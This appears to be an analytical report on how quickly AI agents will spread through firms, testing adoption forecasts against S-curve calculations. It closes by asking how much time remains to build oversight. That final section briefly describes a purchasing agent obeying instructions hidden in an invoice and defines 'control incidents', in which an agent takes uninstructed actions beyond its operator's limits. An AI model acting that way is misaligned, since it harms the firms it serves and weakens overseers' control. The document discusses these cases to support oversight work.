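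That example also suggests that a product change can speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically chooses when to think. The change removed a barrier that nearly all users had failed to overcome themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access to new models has probably made adoption slightly faster. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, though even then they expect limits outside the technology to remain, such as the years a clinical trial takes. They have kept this view as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace, so better models alone would not disprove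 their view.

Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that society may resist change more than it did during the industrial revolution. Most people have not yet received a tangible new product from AI, so they have little reason to welcome the disruption.

### The case that agents will break it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms could skip much of this adaptation. Weaker systems need custom software and reorganised work before they are useful, but Aschenbrenner expects a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents and messages, and uses its existing software. A firm that expects such an agent soon has little reason to rebuild its processes around a weaker one, so use could stay low for some years and then jump.

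*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, summarises this as the claim that agents will solve their own deployment bottlenecks. It lists the speed of diffusion as one of three disagreements that divide forecasters, along with how far current methods can go and how suddenly capabilities will grow.

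In 2023, Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar idea to define when AI can "readily" perform a task. It can do so if a firm could profitably hand the task over after less than a year of engineering and reorganization. This definition makes the effort of fitting AI into a firm part of the measure of capability, and a better system needs less of that effort.

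Unlike all the earlier technologies, AI agents may be able to do part of the work of deploying themselves. People had to redesign factories for electric motors and build masts for mobile phones, but an agent can write the program that connects it to a company's accounts, draft the instructions for using it and test the result.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, takes the argument to its limit. For this pseudonymous blogger, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings, so theahura sees no reason for any human skill to stay out of reach. If that is right, no complement would have to wait for skilled people. It could still have to wait for permission, because an agent that can do a surgeon's work does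 not thereby acquire the right to operate.

Low use of AI today cannot settle the dispute. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is like past technologies. This is right, because Aschenbrenner also predicts a slow start. Evidence about the complements and the other things that slowed earlier technologies is more useful.

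### Do agents make their complements cheaper?

Software offers the best evidence that AI agents differ from earlier technologies. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved the programming tool Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

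Savings on this scale change the calculation that kept belt-driven factories open. Suppose the old method needed six engineers for a year at $250,000 each, or $1.5 million. The new method costs $120,000 for AI and about $75,000 for one engineer's time, or about $195,000 in total. If the new software saves the company $300,000 a year, it pays for itself in about eight months instead of five years. Including the supporting team's time would lengthen the payback period, but probably to nowhere near five years.

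A rewrite is an unusually easy project, however, because engineers can see from the old program what the new one has to do, then run both and compare the results. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for what it does. He says that agents are speeding up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. Even if coding took no time, a team could complete only one and a half times as many projects. Deciding and delivering may even take longer, because a team that can write more code has more possible projects to choose between and more code to maintain.

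GitHub's project shrank by far more than a third, so this limit does not apply to every project. It probably applies to new products, where engineers first have to find out what customers want.

Many complements are not software. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment in which workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but the tool had little effect on how many tasks they did or which ones. Johnston and colleagues also cite research by Mert Demirer and co-authors, who found that AI brings the largest gains when it can carry out consecutive steps. Large gains on single tasks lead to smaller gains in the final product because people still have to do the steps that follow.

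To automate a whole chain, a firm needs agents that are reliable as well as capable. An agent that completes 70 per cent of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70 per cent, and the firm can then assign it just those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so somebody has to check everything. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team therefore measured agents' consistency, their robustness to small changes in the environment, whether they could tell that they had failed, and whether their failures were recoverable. Across models released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

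A gain of a few percentage points in reliability can make a large difference over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without error about 60 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent per step this rises to about 90 per cent. Narayanan's measures are not success rates per step, so this arithmetic does not apply to them directly, but slow progress in reliability could still take agents past a useful threshold quite suddenly.

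Agents also have to learn how a particular company works. Some of this knowledge is easy to pass on. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6 per cent of Codex users use "skills", shared instructions for complex workflows, and that each week more than a tenth manage at least three agents at once. These users have begun to reorganise their own work around agents. But much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, and the people who have it may not want to share it. Bryan points out that a worker may conceal how much time a new system saves, and that managers whose careers depend on an agent's choices will try to influence it.

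OpenAI's staff show how quickly agents can spread once the complements exist. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the number of tokens that the median employee in a legal role generated with Codex and ChatGPT rose 13-fold. These employees had unlimited use, management support, and colleagues who knew the tools well. OpenAI supplied all of this, so the increase doesn't show that agents can supply it elsewhere.

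Companies in general seem to pay for the complements before they benefit. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that "deep" adoption, in which a company uses AI to carry out tasks in its business processes, rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 5.7 per cent in 2025. Companies in the early stages of integration were 1 to 3 per cent less profitable than non-adopters, while deep adopters were around 6 per cent more profitable. This fits the productivity J-curve, although companies that were already doing well may have found it easier to adopt AI deeply.

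There is therefore good evidence that agents make their own software cheap, but the claim that they can reorganise a company still depends on abilities nobody has demonstrated in an ordinary firm.

### Do agents have a critical mass?

Most agents today are useful to a person even if nobody else has one, as a coding agent is to a programmer and hybrid seed was to an Iowa farmer. More users make agents more useful indirectly, by giving developers a reason to build tools for agents. The Model Context Protocol strengthens this effect because any agent that follows the standard can use the same tool. Developers have already published well over 100,000 such tools, so a shortage of users is unlikely to stop them from building more.

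A critical mass is more likely where agents from different firms deal with each other, for example in purchasing. Suppose that an agent saves a buyer $10 of staff time per order if the supplier also has an agent, and $4 if it has to exchange emails with a person. Running and checking the agent costs $5 per order. If s is the share of suppliers with agents, then

average saving per order = 4 + 6s

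and the agent pays for itself only if s is more than one-sixth. Below about 17 per cent, buyers have no reason to start. But if the cost falls to $3, the agent is worth having even when no supplier has one, and the critical mass disappears.

Early mobile phone users could call landlines, and AI agents can similarly email people who don't have agents. Because agents can also use ordinary websites, a critical mass should matter only for uses that bring little benefit until both sides have agents. Cheaper and better models will make such uses rarer.

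The other party to a transaction can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for customers. Bryan ranks five hurdles for agents by difficulty, and the hardest is getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to allow them. Technical standards solve only part of this problem. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025, gives agents from different makers a common way to exchange messages, but a correctly formatted message does not prove that an agent represents the company it names.

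One firm's use of agents may sometimes force other firms to use them too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe fields such as law and scientific research as arms races. If one side in a lawsuit uses agents to file many more documents, the other side needs agents to read them. Such a race would speed up adoption, perhaps greatly, without producing much value for society.

On balance, the need for a critical mass is a weak argument for either slow deployment or a sudden take-off, because agents that work well alone can spread without one.

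### Do law, liability and licensing hold agents back?

Bryan imagines agents negotiating a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than anyone could understand. It is unclear who would sign it, or whether that person should be liable for terms they could not read. He adds that if agents are to place orders, the law needs a way to connect each agent to an owner. Improving the models does not resolve these questions, which legislatures and courts usually take years to settle.

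Existing rules already limit some uses. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from leaving decisions to AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier.

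Unreliability would limit the use of agents in these fields even without the law. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision. A hospital might safely automate one narrow task with software built for it, or let a general agent help a doctor who checks the results, but it cannot yet safely let a general agent care for patients unsupervised. Rules that require a person to be responsible therefore mostly forbid uses that a careful hospital would avoid anyway.

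How much work the law keeps from agents depends on what it requires a person to do. About a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence. Most licences restrict who may take responsibility for the work and place few limits on who prepares it. A lawyer may sign a contract that an agent drafted, as many already sign contracts drafted by junior colleagues. If checking the agent's draft takes a fifth of the time that writing it did, one lawyer can handle five times as many contracts under the present rules. Licensing then limits how many contracts each lawyer can sign, but it becomes the main barrier only once the checking is more burdensome than the law needs it to be.

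Translation, where licences rarely matter, shows that people can delegate work to machines very quickly while employment stays stable. Google reported in 2016 that its translation service already handled more than 100 billion words a day, far more than all the world's translators could. Nobody would have paid a translator to do most of that work. Narayanan notes that the number of translators has stayed more or less stable even though AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, and he takes this as a sign that AI does not simply replace workers. Stable employment is therefore a poor measure of how fast agents are spreading.

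The argument that high-stakes uses will come last remains strong, but it explains much less about ordinary office work, where mistakes are usually easy to correct and no regulator has to approve the software. Legal barriers can also fall quickly, as they did when European governments licensed competing mobile networks, so slow progress in a regulated field may not last.

### Can new firms bypass slow ones?

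Most established firms may adapt slowly, but *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, will out-compete them.

Competition could work faster in offices than it did in factories. Owners of belt-driven factories could survive new rivals because they had already paid for their buildings and machines. Office firms have less of this advantage because they own much less equipment. Suppose an accounting firm spends $100 on each set of accounts, of which $80 is wages and $20 is rent, computers and software. It has already paid $10 of that $20, so it must charge at least $90 to keep going. A newcomer built around agents spends $70: $40 on people who direct and check the agents, $10 on running them and the same $20 on everything else. It could charge almost $20 less than the old firm's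 minimum and still cover its costs.

The result depends on how much checking agents need. If checking brings the newcomer's wages to $60, its total cost rises to $90 and it loses its advantage. When agents are unreliable, firms therefore have a reason to adopt them slowly and face less competition from newcomers if they do.

So far, most evidence from ordinary firms suggests that agents favour large companies. In the McKinsey survey, only large organisations were scaling agents more widely than a year earlier. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the gap between firms could widen if larger ones with more research and other intangible assets adopt AI earlier and integrate it better, even though everyone can buy the same models. Investors may also give most companies little encouragement to adopt AI deeply. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that the stock market seems to have rewarded deep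 adoption more in technology than in other sectors.

New firms, however, lack the established habits and equipment that even a small older firm has to protect. On GitHub, coding agents are far more common in new projects than in older ones. Some start-ups have also grown very fast with few employees. Lovable, a Swedish company, reported in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, with about 45 employees. But Lovable sells a tool that writes software, so its customers were already keen on AI, and it did not need a licence to practise or a long record of trust.

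American retail in the 1990s shows that new shops can transform an industry by replacing old ones, even if existing shops barely improve. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in output per hour came from new shops that replaced less productive ones. Most of the successful new shops were branches of national chains, so established companies did much of the replacing. An insurer could do the same by opening a new division built around agents and letting its old offices close as their contracts run out. Apart from software companies, no firms have yet used agents to replace rivals in this way on any measured scale. Firms in industries such as insurance or accounting would first need agents that require so little checking that they lower costs.

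## Forecasts of agent adoption checked by calculation

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, describes how a new general purpose technology usually affects the economy. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it widely, and only later do productivity and employment figures change. Forecasters have made predictions about AI at each of these stages, and readers often mistake a prediction about one stage for one about another.

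In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast what AI will be able to do. Gartner (2025), which advises companies on technology, forecast how many agent projects will fail and how many work decisions agents will make. Two months later, it forecast how much business software will contain agents (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a survey of technology executives about their plans, and the Census Bureau asks American firms whether they expect to use AI within six months.

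| Who made the forecast | Prediction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Capability |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of business applications contain agents by the end of 2026 | Software on sale |
| Executives surveyed by Gartner, 2026 | Over 60% of organisations have deployed agents within two years, up from 17% | First use of agents |
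| American firms, end of 2025 | Over 20% use AI in the first half of 2026 | First use of any AI |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Over 40% of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Project failures |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of daily work decisions by 2028 | Heavy use |

### Capability forecasts

Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

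Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

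These forecasts cover the use of agents only inside AI companies, where the speed-up comes from staff already delegating a lot of research to agents. For everyone else, they give a date by which a sufficiently capable system might exist.

Reading "can automate all white-collar work" as a forecast that firms will have automated it makes the forecast much more extreme. Just getting 90 per cent of American firms to use any AI by the end of 2027 would require the share to rise from 21 per cent in about a year and a half. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, that means a speed of about 2.2 a year, nearly six times the speed in early 2026 and twice the speed at which hybrid corn spread in Iowa.

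Specialists can also mistake forecasts of feasibility for forecasts of adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn that much disagreement about AI timelines comes from mixing up capability, deployment and change in society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the later date also requires economic deployment, which suggests that researchers expected deployment to take 69 years. But the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, which consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence of how much a question's wording affects forecasts than of how slowly AI will spread.

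Capability forecasts also change quickly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the forecasts moved earlier again. Over roughly the first half of that period, the share of American firms using AI rose by about three percentage points. One surprising result can shift a capability forecast by years, but adoption depends on the decisions of millions of firms that may not have heard of the result.

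### How earlier forecasts turned out

Firms' predictions of their own AI use are among the few forecasts that researchers can repeatedly check against outcomes. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of American firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. The table's figures for 2023 and 2025 come from TechInformed, and those for early 2025 come from Allen.

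| When firms were asked | What they expected within six months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | The share using AI grows by over a quarter | It grew by 14% |
| Start of 2025 | About 9% use AI | About 9% did |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% use AI | Just over 21% did |

Firms at first expected adoption to grow nearly twice as fast as it did. Adoption then briefly grew faster than they expected, and after that their expectations were close to actual growth. Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve. The Census Bureau's change of wording in November 2025 may have exaggerated the underestimate in the middle period, because an expectation under the old, narrow question would look too low beside a result under the new one. The last row does not have this problem, since both figures must come from the new question.

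According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. That error is large relative to the change being predicted, because use often changes by only 2 or 3 points in six months. At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of firms used AI. Firms expected the share to grow by a little over 2 points and it grew by a little over 3, so they underestimated the growth by about a third. Their predictions were still more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have missed by a little over 3 points.

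Predictions that 2025 would be the year of agents did worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Some companies did start using agents, especially for software work, but the change in output is hard to find. Even in October 2026, Moore (2026) reported in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that only 3 per cent of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals for AI.

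The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, was more careful. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but that these would "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged both predictions largely right in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They were grading their own work, but evidence from business surveys and coding projects supports their judgment.

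Their numerical forecasts were too optimistic about capability. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, would reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. They found that overall progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, however. OpenAI earned about $20 billion a year, compared with the $18 billion they had predicted. In a separate survey, forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Revenue is a rough measure of how heavily customers use AI, so these results suggest that forecasters can overestimate the technology and still underestimate what committed users will spend on it.

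### Large organisations that scale agents

Two survey results and a ceiling are enough to draw an S-curve. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 27 per cent of large organisations were scaling agents in 2025 and 40 per cent in 2026. On a logistic curve, ln(S/(K − S)) rises by the same amount every year, where S is the share and K the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 per cent,

2025: ln(27/73) = −0.99

2026: ln(40/60) = −0.41

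The speed is the difference, 0.59 a year. At 90 per cent the logarithm is ln(90/10) = 2.20, which is 2.6 above its current level, so reaching it takes 2.6/0.59 = 4.4 years. At that speed, half of large organisations would be scaling agents by early 2027 and 90 per cent by the autumn of 2030.

| Change to the calculation | Years from 2026 until 50% | Years from 2026 until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 4.4 |
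| Ten months between the surveys instead of twelve | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| True rise of 8 points instead of 13 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| True rise of 18 points instead of 13 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Ceiling of 80% | 0.8 | never |
| Ceiling of 60% | 1.0 | never |
| Speed of electric motors in American factories, 1909–1929 | 3.4 | 22 |

McKinsey's two surveys were about ten months apart. The first ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, and the second from 4 May to 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

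Sampling error matters more. With 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026 and perhaps 700 in 2025, the true rise could have been anywhere from 8 to 18 points, and reaching 90 per cent could take from three to seven and a half years. These ranges assume that McKinsey's respondents are a random sample, which they are not.

As with any young technology, the ceiling makes little difference at first. With ceilings of 100, 80 and 60 per cent, the share in mid-2027 would be 55, 53 and 50 per cent, too close to distinguish reliably in the next survey. A year later the shares would be 68, 64 and 55 per cent, and the gap between the shares for the highest and lowest ceilings would start to be detectable.

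The last row of the table uses the rate at which electric motors' share of factory power rose from 25 to 78 per cent over twenty years, about 0.12 a year. By this comparison, agents are spreading about five times as fast in large organisations, but the motor figure measures intensity of use, while the agent figure is closer to first use.

Scaling within a single department is much rarer. Of all respondents, 12 per cent are scaling agents in IT and, according to IDM, 3 per cent in manufacturing. Even if both shares grew at the speed of 0.59 found among large organisations, reaching half of organisations would take more than three years in IT and about six years in manufacturing.

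The method gives no date for smaller organisations, because their share stayed at 22 per cent and so the speed is zero. Even if chance had hidden a rise of 3 points, they would need about 19 years to reach 90 per cent. Models improved greatly between the two surveys, so better models alone did not raise adoption among smaller organisations.

A curve through two points can also produce an absurd forecast. Plumb reported that firms' trust in agents fell from 75 to 56 per cent. An S-curve through those two figures would bring the share below 10 per cent by the end of November 2026.

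### American firms that use any AI

The Census Bureau's survey has a much larger sample, but it counts any use of AI, not just agents. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to about 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The same method gives a speed of 0.38 a year. At that speed, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029, and 90 per cent in 2035.

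| Change to the calculation | Years from mid-2026 until 50% | Years from mid-2026 until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| True rise of 2.2 points instead of 3 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| True rise of 3.8 points instead of 3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Speed in the year to September 2025, under the old question | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Ceiling of 75% | 3.9 | never |
| Ceiling of 50% | never | never |

About 20,000 firms answer each fortnightly survey, and sampling error alone puts the rise between about 2.2 and 3.8 points. The Census Bureau sends each survey to 200,000 firms, so about nine in ten do not reply. If they differ from the firms that do, the estimated level of adoption is wrong, although the trend may still be roughly right. The fortnightly rate was also no higher than 20 per cent until early May, so either it jumped in the following weeks or Highfill and Samuels averaged the answers differently. In both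 cases, the estimated speed of adoption depends on a small difference between two rounded figures.

Under the old question, the share grew by 3.9 points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7 to 9.6 per cent. That is a speed of 0.56. Adoption may have slowed since then, or the old question may have picked up a different group of firms.

A ceiling of 100 per cent is implausible for American firms. Allen notes that about 57 per cent of them have fewer than five employees, and a window cleaner who works alone may never need AI. But the ceiling is as hard to detect for American firms as for large organisations, because the share in mid-2027 would be about 28 per cent with a ceiling of 100 per cent and about 27 per cent with a ceiling of 50 per cent.

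These calculations are still a useful check on forecasts of sudden change. If the share of firms using AI is well above 30 per cent in mid-2027, adoption will have sped up, whatever the ceiling of the S-curve. The S-curve for agents could be steeper because they started later.

### What Gartner's forecasts require

Gartner predicted in June 2025 that 33 per cent of business applications would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. In August it predicted 40 per cent by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 per cent. If adoption follows an S-curve, the June forecast implies only about 7 per cent at the end of 2026. Gartner may have counted simpler agents in August, since that forecast refers to "task-specific" ones, but if it didn't, it raised its forecast sharply in two months.

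| Rise in adoption | S-curve speed per year |
|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory power, United States, 1909–1929 | 0.12 |
| American firms that use any AI, first half of 2026 | 0.38 |
| Large organisations that scale agents, 2025–2026 | 0.59 |
| Gartner's June forecast for applications that include agents | 0.97 |
| Technology executives' plans to deploy agents | 1.0 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.02 |
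| Gartner's August forecast for applications that include agents | 1.9 |

The August forecast requires the fastest rise in the table, but it is also the easiest to achieve, because it depends on software makers rather than their customers. A company that sells accounting software can add an agent in an update, much as mobile operators upgraded their networks to 4G, and thousands of firms will then have one without choosing to adopt it. The record therefore supports expecting agents to arrive in existing software in much less than the eight years or so that the older technologies imply for an average 2025 invention.

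Sellers also have an incentive to relabel older products as agents. Gartner calls this "agent washing" and estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones. If many applications contain agents in name only, the 40 per cent forecast could come true without much change in how people work.

The executives' plans are harder to fulfil. For the share of organisations that have deployed agents to rise from 17 to 60 per cent within two years, adoption would have to be about as fast as that of hybrid corn in Iowa. At the speed McKinsey found among large organisations, the share would reach 40 per cent in two years, and at the Census Bureau's speed for AI in general it would reach 31 per cent. Early results are also a reason for caution, because American firms expected nearly twice the growth in AI use that followed. A share of about 30 to 45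 per cent seems more likely than 60.

Adoption forecasts also depend on what executives mean by an agent. Gartner (2025) found that 15 per cent of leaders responsible for business applications were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Only 7 per cent strongly agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years, and another 29 per cent somewhat agreed. Many of the agents in the 60 per cent forecast would probably have a person approving their actions.

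Agent adoption could be fast even if Gartner's forecast that over 40 per cent of agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 comes true. Suppose that each project has a 40 per cent chance of cancellation, independently of the others. A firm with one project then has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with none, while a firm with five has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Cancellations would therefore hardly reduce the number of large companies that use agents, but could leave many small ones without any.

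Gartner expected rising costs, unclear business value and poor risk control to cause the cancellations. One of its analysts in Japan was still discussing the forecast in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The forecast will be hard to check because there is no public register of agent projects and companies seldom announce cancellations.

### Heavy use and economic effects

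The best available data on heavy use come from the survey of American workers by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Allen gives its results for November 2025 and the change over the previous year, which is enough to draw two more S-curves. Over that year, the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs at all rose from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent, and the share who had used it every day in the previous week rose from 9.1 to 12 per cent.

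| American workers | Speed per year | Half of workers | 90% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their jobs at all | 0.42 | Autumn 2026 | End of 2031 |
| Use it every day | 0.31 | Spring 2032 | Mid-2039 |

Assuming that all workers eventually adopt AI, daily use reaches half of them more than five years after occasional use does. Both dates are probably too early for the whole workforce, since cleaners and bricklayers may never use AI every day. But if agents improve quickly, daily use could speed up in a way that one year's data do not show. If daily use spread only as fast as electric motors did in factories, it would reach half of workers in about 2042.

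AI use can also be light. Allen reports that 35 per cent of executives in an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey, the largest group, used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29 per cent used it for one to five hours. Gartner found that only 22 per cent of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted what it calls an AI-first approach.

Gartner makes a much higher forecast, that agents will make 15 per cent of daily work decisions in 2028. If half of all workers use agents by then, each user would have to leave an average of 30 per cent of decisions to them. In August 2025, American workers who used generative AI did so for only about 15 per cent of their working time.

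Whether the forecast comes true may depend on what counts as a decision. Claude Code already makes most of the decisions about how to carry out its work, so programmers may have passed 15 per cent if every choice of a variable name counts. But nothing in the record suggests that most workplaces will reach that share within two years if only decisions that a manager would recognise count. They would first need agents that rarely require checking, and rules about who is responsible for the agents' mistakes.

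Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend on more than forecasts of its capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on the pace of AI progress and its consequences. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

In an invented example, two economists each see a 50 per cent chance of highly capable AI by 2030, and both expect growth of 2 per cent without it. One expects growth of 3 per cent with such AI and the other 8 per cent, so their average forecasts are 2.5 and 5 per cent. If they had agreed on 3 per cent but put the chance of such AI at 30 and 70 per cent, their forecasts would have been almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.7 per cent. Their actual disagreement is about how much such AI would raise growth, so better evidence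 about capability would settle little of it.

Evidence about past effects is also inconclusive. Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity later grew relatively faster in industries where firms had adopted AI to expand their range of products. But where firms had adopted it to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output did not fall significantly. The data cover whole industries, in which most firms did not use AI, so an effect on the adopters could easily have gone unnoticed.

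Managers' expectations are no substitute for such evidence. Allen cites research in which senior leaders expected AI to bring larger productivity gains and lower employment than their workers did. Leaders decide whether to buy agents, so their optimism may be a good sign that first use will keep growing. But heavy use depends on which parts of a job an agent could take over, and workers know more about that.

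## How much time there is to build oversight

Oversight capacity is the people, rules, tools and institutions that can see what AI agents do and correct or stop them. On the calculations above, half of American workers will not use AI every day until about 2032. Governments may need to start building oversight well before then, because some parts of it take years to build and a few organisations already use agents far more heavily than everyone else.

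### What oversight consists of

Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays $200,000 to a fraudulent supplier. To find out why, investigators need a record of the agent's actions, including the messages it read and any approval a person gave. The bank needs to know whose agent placed the order. Other companies using the same agent need to hear about the failure through an incident reporting system. Ideally, an independent tester would have tried this fraud on the agent before anyone bought it, and a trained inspector would have checked the test. Liability rules determine whether the company, the bank or the agent's maker bears the loss.

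| Part of oversight | Dated example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Records of actions | The European Commission proposed automatic logs for high-risk AI systems in April 2021, and the duty starts in December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Technical standards | The Commission requested standards for those systems in May 2023, and the first appeared in October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Identification of agents | The US standards agency began work on agent standards in February 2026 and published design principles for agent identity in October | 8 months so far |
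| Incident reports | Illinois's governor signed a reporting law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 | 6 months |
| Independent tests | Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and a year later it published a test of a model that it had examined before release | 1 year |
| Trained inspectors | The EU's AI Act of July 2024 required member states to appoint authorities, and some were still setting them up in July 2026 | Over 2 years |
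| Liability rules | The Commission proposed in September 2022 to make product liability cover software, and the new rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |

Incident reporting is quick to introduce because a legislature can order a handful of companies to send reports to an existing office. The slower parts of oversight need many organisations to agree or a new group of people to learn a trade.

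Technical standards can take a long time to agree on. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the law, so until the standards exist, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires.

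American work on agents is at an earlier stage. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST asked for comments on the security of agents by 9 March and on their identity by 2 April. By late October, Booth and three colleagues had set out design principles for agent identity on NIST's blog, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

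Investigators cannot classify an agent's failure without records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, three American agencies that deal with standards, intelligence and cybersecurity, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice and the purchasing agent followed them, the payment would not count, because somebody instructed it. The company could respond to the fraud by blocking the fraudster's messages, but after a control incident it might have to withdraw the agent, and it can tell which has happened only from a log.

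Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That profession could be small, since Illinois would need only 100 auditors if ten companies met the law's threshold and each audit took a team of ten. But these auditors would be hard to find because they must understand the most advanced models and have no financial interest in the companies that build them, and those companies employ most of the people with that knowledge.

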